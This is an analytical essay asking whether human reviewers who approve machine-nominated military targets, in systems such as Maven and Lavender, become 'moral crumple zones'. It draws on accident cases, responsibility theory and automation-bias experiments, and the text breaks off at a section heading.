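# Reviewers of Algorithmic Targets as Moral Crumple Zones

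## What is a moral crumple zone, and who approves targets that a machine has nominated?

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, introduced the idea to describe nuclear plant operators, airline pilots and the people who sit in self-driving test cars. Armed forces now use software that picks out people, places and objects as possible targets for a human reviewer to approve or reject. The reviewer seems an obvious candidate for the term because they are the person closest to the machine, their approval is on record, and they judge material that other people and programs have already filtered. But Elish's argument is narrower than the phrase suggests, so how well the term fits depends on the details of that argument and on what the reviewer's job involves.

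### Elish's idea

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the term from car design. Engineers build the front of a car to crumple in a collision so that it absorbs the force and protects the driver. In a highly automated system, Elish argues, the human operator instead protects the technology's reputation by bearing the moral and legal consequences of a failure. She allows that this can happen by accident as well as by intention.

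The operators in both of Elish's main cases had limited control, but they still made real mistakes, and she says so. She argues that the press, the public and sometimes the investigators blame the nearest operator for failures that are partly the fault of designers, managers and regulators, who exercised their control earlier and from further away. Identifying a moral crumple zone therefore means comparing someone's share of the blame with their share of the control. Because nobody has a unit for measuring either, the idea is easy to apply loosely.

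The first case is Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The plant shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then opened and jammed, and cooling water drained out. The backup pipes were useless because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days before, and no indicator in the control room showed its position. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. They inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining auxiliary pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on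 human error, and the presidential commission later wrote that without human failures it would have been a minor incident. The commission also found systemic problems and asked for better control-room design, but those findings received less attention. Elish argues that the operators decided wrongly because the control room gave them wrong information, and that the plant's managers, who had known about the clogging for weeks, had chosen not to stop the reactor.

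Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot, which cannot work without that reading, disconnected and left the crew flying without the usual protection against a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. Another pushed while he pulled, and the Airbus controls did not let either feel what the other was doing. At the most extreme angles the stall warning stopped, and it started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, so the correct move set off the alarm. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze. Elish puts the most weight on how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and by that standard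 this one had not failed. The failure arose in the handover between machine and crew, which no certificate covers, so the pilot was the only component left to be at fault. American aviation rules have also made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft for decades, while software has taken over more and more of the flying.

Elish based her argument on two accidents and their press coverage, and did not try to measure how often operators take undue blame. She also discusses a case in which operators escaped it. The Therac-25 was a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. When a technician quickly typed a particular wrong series of commands, the machine released radiation while its display reported an error. The technician, believing that the patient had received nothing, then gave another dose. Patients and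 families might easily have blamed the technicians, but they sued the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake" in a headline.

Elish uses the contrast to work out when crumple zones are likely to form. People blame the operator immediately after a highly public accident, when newspapers need an explanation and investigators do not have one yet. The Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first of them, and by then months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. Blame also seems to need someone who could plausibly have acted. Apart from patients' complaints of pain, a Therac-25 technician had no way of knowing that anything was wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but lacked the information and authority to fix it, and the Air France pilots had enough information but were badly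 placed to use it. Finally, the Therac-25 did not work as its makers intended, whereas the automation at Three Mile Island and on the Air France flight more or less did. A machine that works as intended within a badly arranged system is much harder to blame than a broken one, so attention moves to the person operating it.

This also distinguishes a moral crumple zone from a scapegoat. Someone chooses a scapegoat, usually someone with a reason to divert attention, and almost any victim will do. A moral crumple zone can form without anyone planning it, because certification rules, the layout of the controls and habits of accident reporting can direct blame to the same role every time, even if everyone involved is honest. The technology must also appear faultless, which ordinary scapegoating doesn't require.

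Elish also limits her subject to how people, mainly Americans, perceive blame, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. She does expect these perceptions to influence official reports and court decisions. So a reviewer could be a moral crumple zone in her sense without standing trial, and a conviction alone would not prove that a reviewer was one.

### The Uber safety driver

Elish had presented an early version of the paper in 2015. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, later came close to testing its theory. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the system and intervene if it failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence in *Collision Between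 Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the operator to do so. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone and raised her eyes about one second before impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to adequately address their complacency as contributing factors. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, was harsher on the company, calling the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" (Engadget, *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality*, 2019).

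Prosecutors pursued only one of these lines. In March 2019, the prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and asked the police to look further into Vasquez (Meyer, 2019, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death*). Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. The case ended on 28 July 2023, when Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, an undesignated felony that could become a misdemeanour if she completed her sentence, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation (NHPR, 2023, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*). Her lawyer had argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that her one job was to keep her eyes on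 the road.

This case partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez bore some responsibility, since the NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. Her lawyers said she was reading a work messaging program while the television show played on another phone, but that would still mean she was looking away from the road. Yet she faced a criminal charge, while the company that had switched off emergency braking and handed the task to a bored human did not. That difference is disproportionate even if Vasquez was at fault.

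A less famous example in Elish's article is closer to targeting. In 2015 Tesla proposed that a car driving itself should change lanes only after the human had "signed off" by clicking the turn signal. The car proposes the lane change, and the human confirms it and remains responsible. A target reviewer has a similar role, but with far more procedure.

### From data to strike

Software that nominates targets is a kind of decision-support system. These systems gather data, rank options or suggest targets, and leave the formal decision to a person. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) distinguish them from autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. They also question the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, which they argue it can just as well weaken.

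The reviewer works at one point in what soldiers call the kill chain, the sequence of steps from collecting data to striking a target and assessing the result. Armed forces divide it differently. The fullest public description of the American version is in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the manual for joint targeting. Stripped of most of its abbreviations, the path of a planned target runs roughly like this:

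1. Sensors and informants supply data, and analysts or programs search it for anything that might serve the enemy.
2. An analyst or a program puts an entity forward. This is the nomination, and it opens an electronic folder that will hold the intelligence, planning and legal material on the target.
3. Analysts develop the target. They establish what it is, what it does for the enemy and where a weapon would have to hit it.
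4. If the commander asks, intelligence agencies vet it. The manual reserves this step for targets that carry a high risk of mistaken identity or that may also have a civilian use.
5. A validation board or similar body checks that the target fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander and staff on these questions.
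6. Units propose validated targets for a prioritised list, and the commander approves the list.
7. Planners choose weapons, estimate harm to civilians and assign a unit, which carries out the strike. Analysts then assess the damage.

The manual uses "nomination" again at the sixth step, for targets that have already passed validation. Here the word refers only to the second step when software performs it. Commanders must refer a strike to the Secretary of Defense or the President if the expected civilian harm exceeds a set level. Targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period, go through a compressed procedure called dynamic targeting, in which personnel must answer the same questions in the time available.

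"Reviewer" here means the analyst or officer who checks a machine-nominated target and approves or rejects it before a commander authorises the strike, although no one holds that title. The reviewer might be an intelligence analyst looking at an image the software has highlighted, a targeting officer, or a member of the validation board. Several of them may handle the same target, which raises the problem of many hands. The reviewer does not normally have the authority to order the attack, which the commander decides on with advice from a lawyer.

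A sign-off is a reviewer's or commander's recorded approval of a target. It shows who accepted which target and at what stage. By itself, it doesn't show how long that person looked, which evidence they opened or whether they could practicably have refused. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, illustrates this gap. A program scores a man called Christo seven out of ten for likely membership of the opposing army, which meets the threshold. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips the last of it and confirms the score. The command then quickly signs off on a surveillance drone. Airwars wrote the story as criticism, and it is not evidence of how often real analysts behave this way, but it shows how a file can contain all the required approvals despite very little scrutiny.

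Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine, the joint force commander is ultimately responsible for validating targets. Replies from the agencies that vet a target do not restrict the commander's authority to attack it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the purpose of vetting is to clarify risk and uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". The aviation rule that Elish quotes places formal responsibility on the pilot, who also receives the public blame. American targeting doctrine places formal responsibility a level above the reviewer, so if reviewers do end up as crumple zones, they take blame for decisions that the doctrine makes the commander's responsibility.

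### Maven and Lavender

Two systems come up constantly in arguments about machine nomination. The American one is the Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes it as an AI-based decision-support system that draws in sensor data, highlights images for analysts to review and sends strike requests up the chain of command for approval. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 with drone footage, and Palantir now produces it. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can now also use it to generate target lists by type, rank them by importance and produce new lists after a strike.

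In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military's Lavender system nominated people as targets by rating how likely Gaza residents were to be militants. Officers reportedly approved the names, sometimes after a check lasting seconds. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify terrorists and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

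Much of what the public knows about Maven comes from officials and researchers who admire it, while the account of Lavender comes largely from anonymous insiders. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that without privileged access, it is hard to establish what part such a system played in any given use of force.

Reporting from a conference of Pentagon officials, Harper (2026) wrote in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, twice as many as in January. One official credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day. He did not say how many of those targets the software had nominated and how many were already in the files. Probasco found that an army corps using Maven in exercises could match the performance of the most efficient targeting cell of the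 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, while the older cell had drawn on more than 2,000. On paper the workflow still follows the steps of army doctrine in order, but fewer people handle each target.

Software can take over more of the remaining steps. A former senior defence official, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), saw a fundamental difference between running attacks from Maven and "just coming up with targets and then turning them over to humans for review". Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that with parts of the platform, an operator can already approve a target and the system connects everything else from sensor to weapon. The human then does almost nothing except approve the target. In trials, a soldier on the ground did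 this from a phone or tablet.

### Two claims, and why they need separate tests

The reviewer fits some of Elish's conditions for a moral crumple zone better than others. A classifier with a known error rate will sometimes mark a civilian as a fighter while working exactly to specification, just as the autopilot on Flight 447 stayed within its certificate. Whoever accepted the output is then the obvious person to look to for a fault, and it will appear afterwards that the reviewer could have said no. The condition of publicity fits less well, because an armed force controls the wreckage and the records and can keep the reviewer's name secret. News of a wrongful strike may come out as slowly as news of the Therac-25 accidents did. Others could also be seen as the nearest human, including the commander who authorised the strike and the crew who released the weapon. Elish's theory does not settle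 which of these people the public will blame, or whether it will blame an individual at all.

The first claim is that reviewers absorb blame out of proportion to their control. Supporting it therefore requires evidence of both how much control they have and what happens to them when a strike goes wrong.

The second claim, which also covers strikes that nobody complains about, is that a reviewer's approval lends authority to choices made elsewhere in the chain, by whoever set the threshold, picked the training data or decided how many targets a day the unit should produce. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with an assurance that Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, gave the public during the Iran campaign: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The reassurance works only if the human decision is a real one. Legitimacy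 also has several meanings, and a sign-off can satisfy the procedure, and perhaps the public, without making the strike lawful or morally right.

Either claim can be true while the other is false. Suppose an army investigates every bad strike, attributes each to honest error in a difficult war and punishes nobody. Its reviewers absorb no blame, yet their approvals may have persuaded lawyers, allies and voters that human judgement governed each attack. Now suppose hardly anyone outside the army believes in the review, but a court still convicts the analyst whose name is on the file. The analyst takes the blame even though the review gave the attack little authority.

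Where both hold, they conflict. An armed force that wants a sign-off to confer legitimacy has to present its reviewers as in control. The better it succeeds, the harder it becomes for a reviewer to argue later that the machine, the deadline and the daily quota left no real choice. If that argument succeeds, it casts doubt on every other approval that reviewers gave under the same conditions.

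## Does the reviewer have enough control to be responsible?

Whether a reviewer takes too much blame depends on how much they deserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) reports that philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for an act if and only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it.

### Control, knowledge and four tests

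Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, call the relevant kind of control "guidance control". A person has it when the action comes from their own way of deciding, and that way of deciding responds to reasons. If it had to respond perfectly, anyone who saw the right thing to do and failed to do it would escape responsibility. But responding to some reason in a far-fetched situation is not enough. They settle on a standard in between, which is stricter about a person's ability to recognise reasons than about their readiness to act on them.

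Suppose a target's file contains a payslip showing that he is a municipal plumber. If the reviewer reads it and approves him as a target anyway, they have recognised a reason not to and ignored it. But if their screen never shows the payslip, they can't respond to it, however good their judgement is in general.

The knowledge condition covers awareness of what one is doing, why it matters morally, what may follow from it and, on some views, what else one could have done. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses what he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him. But if he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread, most philosophers would say that he was to blame for his ignorance, and so at least partly to blame for Mary's injury. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an earlier choice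 like throwing away the booklet a "benighting act".

For someone who checks machine-nominated targets, the two conditions come down to four tests:

- **Time.** Could the reviewer examine the case before the decision was due?
- **Access to evidence.** Could they open the intelligence behind the nomination, or did they see only the result?
- **Authority to reject.** Could they refuse, and would a refusal have stopped the nomination from going forward?
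- **Ability to detect an error.** With the time and evidence available, would a wrong nomination have looked any different from a right one?

The authority test mainly concerns control, the evidence and detection tests mainly concern knowledge, and too little time reduces both. Doing well on one test doesn't make up for failing another. A reviewer with complete evidence and enough time still has little control if a superior overrides every refusal, and authority doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell which nominations are wrong.

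### The Lavender testimony

The most detailed public account of reviewers at work comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to *+972* and Local Call. All six had served in the Gaza war and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. The AI Incident Database's *Lavender* (2024) reproduces much of the outlets' investigation.

They said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had nominated and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists wholesale. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

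A senior officer identified as B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". For alleged junior militants, the army required officers at this stage to check only that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. They could do this by listening to a voice. They did not have to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had picked the name. Not having to look at the evidence is different from having no access to it, but the difference hardly matters when each review takes 20 seconds.

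The testimony on authority is more mixed. The officers said that the army in effect asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order, and B. described superiors shouting for more targets. But another officer said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system entirely on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said. Some of these officers evidently had a good deal of freedom to add people to a list, though this doesn't show how free they were to remove them.

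The voice check was weakest at detecting errors. According to B., a common mistake arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. All of them would pass a check for a male voice. Lavender also marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared an operative's name and nickname. One source traced part of the problem to the training data, which included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. On days when targets ran short, the army lowered the score needed to qualify, and the system then marked more people of this kind. The known error rate of about 10% came from one sample, and there is little reason to expect that it held after the army did this.

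The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied much of this in a reply to the *Guardian*. It said Lavender is only a database, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and that its procedures call for a separate assessment of expected civilian harm.

The IDF described what analysts must do and B. described what he did, so both could be telling the truth. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) also found the two accounts partly consistent, and identified the main issue as whether anyone does a proper second analysis after the machine's first one. But the accounts contradict each other on what Lavender is. Footage obtained by *+972* gives the officers' account some support. In it, the head of an Israeli military data science and AI centre, lecturing in 2023, described a system that finds "dangerous people"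 by their likeness to known militants, and said that his staff ranked the results and set the threshold. He also said that people make the final decisions, but the lecture isn't evidence of how carefully they make them.

Anonymous first-hand testimony can show that a practice existed, but it is much weaker evidence of how common the practice was. The 20-second figure comes from one officer and covers one check, after which collateral damage still had to be examined before the strike. The dates don't fit together well either. The investigation puts the wholesale adoption of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but one of the officers said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Testimony from six people cannot establish how many names reviewers rejected across the whole army, or what happened to the reviewers who rejected them.

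The officers had motives too, since someone who calls himself a rubber stamp is moving responsibility onto the machine and his superiors. But B. also said that he and his colleagues "took out thousands of people", which he is unlikely to have invented in self-defence, and he defended the system as more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

If B.'s account is accurate, his review failed the tests of time and detection and, in practice, the test of evidence. It is unclear whether he had the authority to reject a target. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Even a diligent reviewer could therefore check one bad record against another, miss the error, and approve the wrong person.

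### Do people resist bad advice?

More time and better files won't help much if reviewers defer to the machine regardless. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or despite contrary evidence. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested for a similar tendency in a simulated drone campaign. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. Each person did this twelve times. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its advice was in fact random.

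In the first experiment, 135 university students changed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed with them. Their initial answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but where the robot disagreed, only 53.8% of their final answers were right. The effect was larger in the second experiment, where 423 American adults online switched in 67.3% of disagreements and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, worse than chance. Decisions about whether to kill changed about as often as identifications did. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or projected on a screen. Even a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box changed people's minds 65.1% of the time, and a text box is closer to what a target reviewer sees.

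These participants were not analysts, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. They designed it to be hard and to leave people unsure. Participants who kept their answers had initially been more confident (about 66 out of 100) than those who changed them (about 49). Deferring to an adviser when unsure is reasonable if the adviser is reliable, and nobody told the participants whether their answers were right. They also had nothing to check, because the symbol had disappeared. An analyst with a proper file might do better. On the other hand, participants gave their own answers before they heard from the robot, whereas a reviewer starts with the machine's nomination and has no earlier answer to defend. That probably makes it easier to defer, though the experiment didn't test this.

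A more recent study did use military participants, although they were not checking targets. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser on command exercises that included target validation. The cadets then faced a dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. They were about as likely to do so for the human (48%) as for the robot (49%). The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of the 30 changed again. No group answered the question twice without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. Still, the near-identical rates suggest that replacing the machine with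 a human colleague would not by itself make reviewers more independent.

In Holbrook's experiments, people stuck with their own judgement in roughly a third to two fifths of their disagreements with the robot, so a reviewer can't claim that automation bias left them no choice. But if most people under such conditions give way, then whoever designs the review can expect it and shares responsibility for the result. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, draw on Aristotle in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* to argue that people form their judgement by exercising it, so staff who repeatedly defer to software may lose the ability to judge for themselves. They call this "moral deskilling". They offer no measurements of it, but if they are right, a reviewer who passes the detection test in the first month could fail it by the twelfth.

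### What the pace of review changes

A hypothetical example separates the reviewer's contribution from that of the person who sets the schedule. Software nominates 300 people, 30 of them wrongly. A careful reviewer catches a tenth of the errors with 20-second checks and three fifths with 20-minute checks, and never rejects a correct nomination.

| Time per nomination | Total review time | Errors caught | Errors approved |
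| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 100 minutes | 3 | 27 |
| 20 minutes | 100 hours | 18 | 12 |

At either pace, the reviewer has signed every wrong nomination that gets through. They can catch three errors however rushed they are, and twelve get through even with 20 minutes per nomination, perhaps because the underlying records are false. Whoever sets the pace determines whether the other 15 are caught.

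The quick check barely lowers the error rate, from 10% of nominations before review to about 9% of those approved (27 of 297). The slow check lowers it to about 4%, and each additional error it catches takes roughly six and a half hours of work.

One of the Lavender officers defended the shortcut by saying that in war there is no time to build a case against every target. That is less obvious when 37,000 names at 20 minutes each would take about 12,300 hours, or 15 to 16 days for 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts. An army might have good reasons not to use its analysts that way, and a serious check might take far longer than 20 minutes. But the time available for each name depends on how many analysts are assigned, what threshold produces the 37,000 names and when someone wants them, and the reviewer listening for a male voice usually decides none of these.

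### Bad, mad and cooked

Kate Devitt (2022), of the University of Queensland, calls people in this position "cooked" apples. The term builds on Neta Crawford's observation that armies typically blame excessive civilian deaths on individuals, either "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to navigate decisions in war. Cooked apples are good personnel who follow orders and want to protect civilians. The military has put them in an untenable position, for instance by letting software take over the thinking for which they remain answerable. They then suffer undeserved blame, or moral injury, the psychological harm of feeling ethically compromised by one's own work.

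Crawford also separates genuine accidents from systemic harm, which results from an army's rules, training and procedures, and argues that armies tend to record systemic harm as accidental. The 15 errors in the example are systemic in this sense because their total results from the schedule, even though each looks like an honest slip by an analyst.

Devitt applies the idea to the Uber crash. Uber had dropped the second employee from its test cars the year before, which left the driver with more to do and nobody to talk to. Researchers had already been studying lapses of attention since the end of the Second World War, and British naval radar operators had missed more and more signals as their watches went on. Devitt concludes that Uber should have known the behaviour it expected was unrealistic for a reasonable human.

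Her diagnosis is useful because it focuses on the job, which an army can inspect and change, and she proposes ways to spot such conditions before deployment. But the category is loose because it covers both people whom others blame unfairly and people who blame themselves, and these may be different people. B. fits it awkwardly. He said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made the bombing easier, which is closer to what Devitt calls moral disengagement than to injury. Yet he also said that a strike expected to kill more than 100 civilians crossed "some red line". "Cooked" describes a reviewer's working conditions, and someone in an untenable job can still be lazy and do less than those conditions allow.

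### Does limited control excuse the reviewer?

The reviewer has enough control to be only partly responsible. Control and blame both come in degrees, so a reviewer who could have done a little is responsible for that little. The knowledge condition also excuses the Lavender officers less than it might seem to, because they knew that some names were wrong, even if they didn't know which. If an officer approves 24 names in a day, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of being a mistake, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%.

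Philosophers disagree about whether that kind of knowledge is enough. Some hold that a person must foresee the specific kind of harm that occurs, while others require only that the person believe somebody would or might be harmed. The officers would easily meet the general standard, and arguably the specific one too, since they expected that an approved man might be bombed at home and knew that some of the men were not militants. They had no means of preventing a particular mistake, but they could have declined to vouch for a batch.

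A harder objection is that a reviewer who knows the task is impossible and accepts it anyway may be responsible for accepting it, just as John is responsible for throwing away the booklet. On this view, agreeing to 20 seconds a name is a benighting act, and the ignorance that follows is no excuse. B. had some idea of what he was giving up. He said that officers at first checked that the machine was not confused, and later dropped every check except whether the target was a man.

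The objection has force, but how much depends on what the reviewer knew at the time and what else they could have done. B. had been drafted after the 7 October attack. A conscript or reservist who refuses an assignment may be punished, and someone else will probably replace them and work at the same speed. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that a role should be practically achievable with the support available and shouldn't conflict with the person's other duties. If a reviewer is told to verify each target and also to meet a quota that rules out verification, the role fails both conditions, and the fault lies first with whoever assigned it.

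That doesn't completely clear the reviewer, who may have had options short of refusing outright. They could ask for more time, report that the phones are repeatedly found with the wrong people, or write on the file that they had checked only the target's sex. A reviewer who tried these things without success bears little responsibility for the arrangement, while one who understood the problem and said nothing for weeks bears more. Their fault is helping to keep a bad system running, which is different from carelessly approving a particular man.

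Some philosophers would apply a much stricter test for culpable ignorance. They say that people are to blame for what they don't know only if their ignorance results from an earlier act they knew was wrong. If they didn't know that act was wrong either, we have to look further back, and may never find a culpable choice. This test would excuse a great many reviewers, and a great many commanders as well. In the Lavender case, however, the army had found an error rate of about 10% in its own sample before it approved the lists, so whoever gave that approval would find it hard to plead ignorance of the risk.

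### Negligent reviewer or crumple zone?

One way to tell whether a reviewer is at fault or a moral crumple zone is to ask whether a competent, careful person with the same deadline, file and powers would have caught the error. If so, the reviewer was negligent. If not, the reviewer may still be at fault for knowingly helping to keep those conditions in place when they could realistically have objected. A reviewer who is not at fault in either way, but takes the blame while the people who set the conditions do not, is a moral crumple zone. Courts apply their own standards of fault and may reach a different answer.

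The imaginary substitute has to be careful rather than typical. Most of Holbrook's participants deferred to a random robot, so comparing a reviewer with the average colleague would excuse almost any deference. The substitute must also have human limits, because it would be as unfair to judge an analyst against somebody who never tires during a ten-hour shift as it would be to judge a radar operator that way.

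In the hypothetical example, a reviewer who has 20 seconds per name and approves all 30 wrong nominations is negligent about three of them and should not be blamed for the other 27, which were beyond their control. If the commander had allowed 20 minutes per name and the reviewer had used 20 seconds in order to leave early, the reviewer would be negligent about 18. The signatures would look the same in both cases, so an investigator would need to know how much time the reviewer had, how much they used and what the file contained.

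B.'s responsibility depends on the mistake he made. If he approved targeting a man who had borrowed his brother's phone, a careful officer with the same 20 seconds and the same voice check would have approved it too, so B. is responsible only for going along with the procedure. If he approved targeting a woman because he hadn't bothered to listen, he was negligent even by the standards of the job the army gave him.

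## How does responsibility spread along the kill chain?

Many of the errors a reviewer approves begin with somebody else. A clerk links a phone to the wrong man, an engineer trains a classifier on the wrong people, or an officer lowers the score needed to make someone a target. At least seven kinds of contributor shape a strike on a machine-nominated target, and each relies on work they cannot redo.

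### What each contributor decides

The table lists them roughly in the order their work reaches the target file. It is simplified, because armed forces divide the work differently and one person may hold several of these roles.

| Contributor | Decides | Takes on trust | Can block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeper of the target database | Which records to add, merge, update or delete | Informants, sensors, phone registers and other agencies' files | A bad record, before anyone builds on it |
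| Developer or vendor | What data to train on and what the screen shows | The labels on the data, and the military's account of how it will use the system | A release or an update, but rarely a single nomination |
| Person who sets the threshold | What score makes someone a nominee, and so how many names come out | The scores and the test results | Whole groups of nominations at once |
| Reviewer | Whether this nomination goes forward | The records, the translations and the score | One nomination, if superiors accept the refusal |
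| Legal adviser | Whether the strike, as described, would be lawful | The identification of the target and the estimate of civilian harm | Formally nothing where the lawyer only advises, though an objection may stop a strike |
| Commander | Whether to order the attack | That the people below did their checks | Any strike, and the whole procedure |
| Weapon crew | When and how to release the weapon | The coordinates and the description of the target | A release, if what they see contradicts the briefing |

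People who can block many targets at once tend to see less of each case than people who review targets individually. Whoever sets the threshold can remove 500 names at once by raising it, without reading about any of them. A reviewer who spent 20 minutes on each name would need about 167 hours, and could reject only the ones whose files looked wrong.

In the fictional strike that Airwars describes, someone carrying a phone enters a monitored area and sends a text, which software translates as including the words "launching soon". The analyst doesn't speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The phrase triggers an emergency protocol, a phone register links the SIM card to Christo, and because of the emergency the analyst has only three minutes to review the evidence against him. If the translation was wrong, the same mistake helped to make him a suspect and took away the time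 to check. People other than the analyst decided that an unchecked machine translation could start the protocol and how many translators to put on a shift, and their names probably don't appear in Christo's file.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that concentrating on the human at the end of the process diverts attention from earlier stages such as preparing the data. Civilian government has had the same problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, draw on research into public agencies, where digital systems moved much of case managers' once wide discretion to the programmers who turn legislation into software and the analysts who handle the data. Citizens rarely see either group. Like these case managers, a target reviewer still handles each case but has less left to decide.

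### Many hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the group as a whole, and Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person had caused and whether they had acted willingly.

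Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that this approach gets further than people expect if investigators describe the outcome precisely enough. Perhaps no single person caused an oil spill, but someone skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, investigators may be unable to say who in a kill chain "killed the wrong man" but easily identify who lowered the threshold without retesting the system. Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance, arguing that an executive need not have foreseen which subordinate would make a mistake, because some patterns of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them. Reviewers approving targets too quickly under a quota is surely one such pattern.

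Thompson cites the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example of how not to handle responsibility. The commission chose not to assign individual blame, and its report described management failures in the passive voice, as in "information was not shared" and "analysis was not pooled". Thompson objects that nobody can redesign a job from such sentences, because they leave out who failed to do what. An inquiry that concludes only that a target "was misidentified" has the same defect.

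Even a thorough inquiry may find that the individual faults add up to much less than the harm. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which people are responsible for different features of it. After a wrongful strike, one officer may be responsible for the high error rate, another for the lack of time and a reviewer for missing an obvious clue in the file, though from outside the case often looks like a void.

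### Bugs, scapegoats and owners

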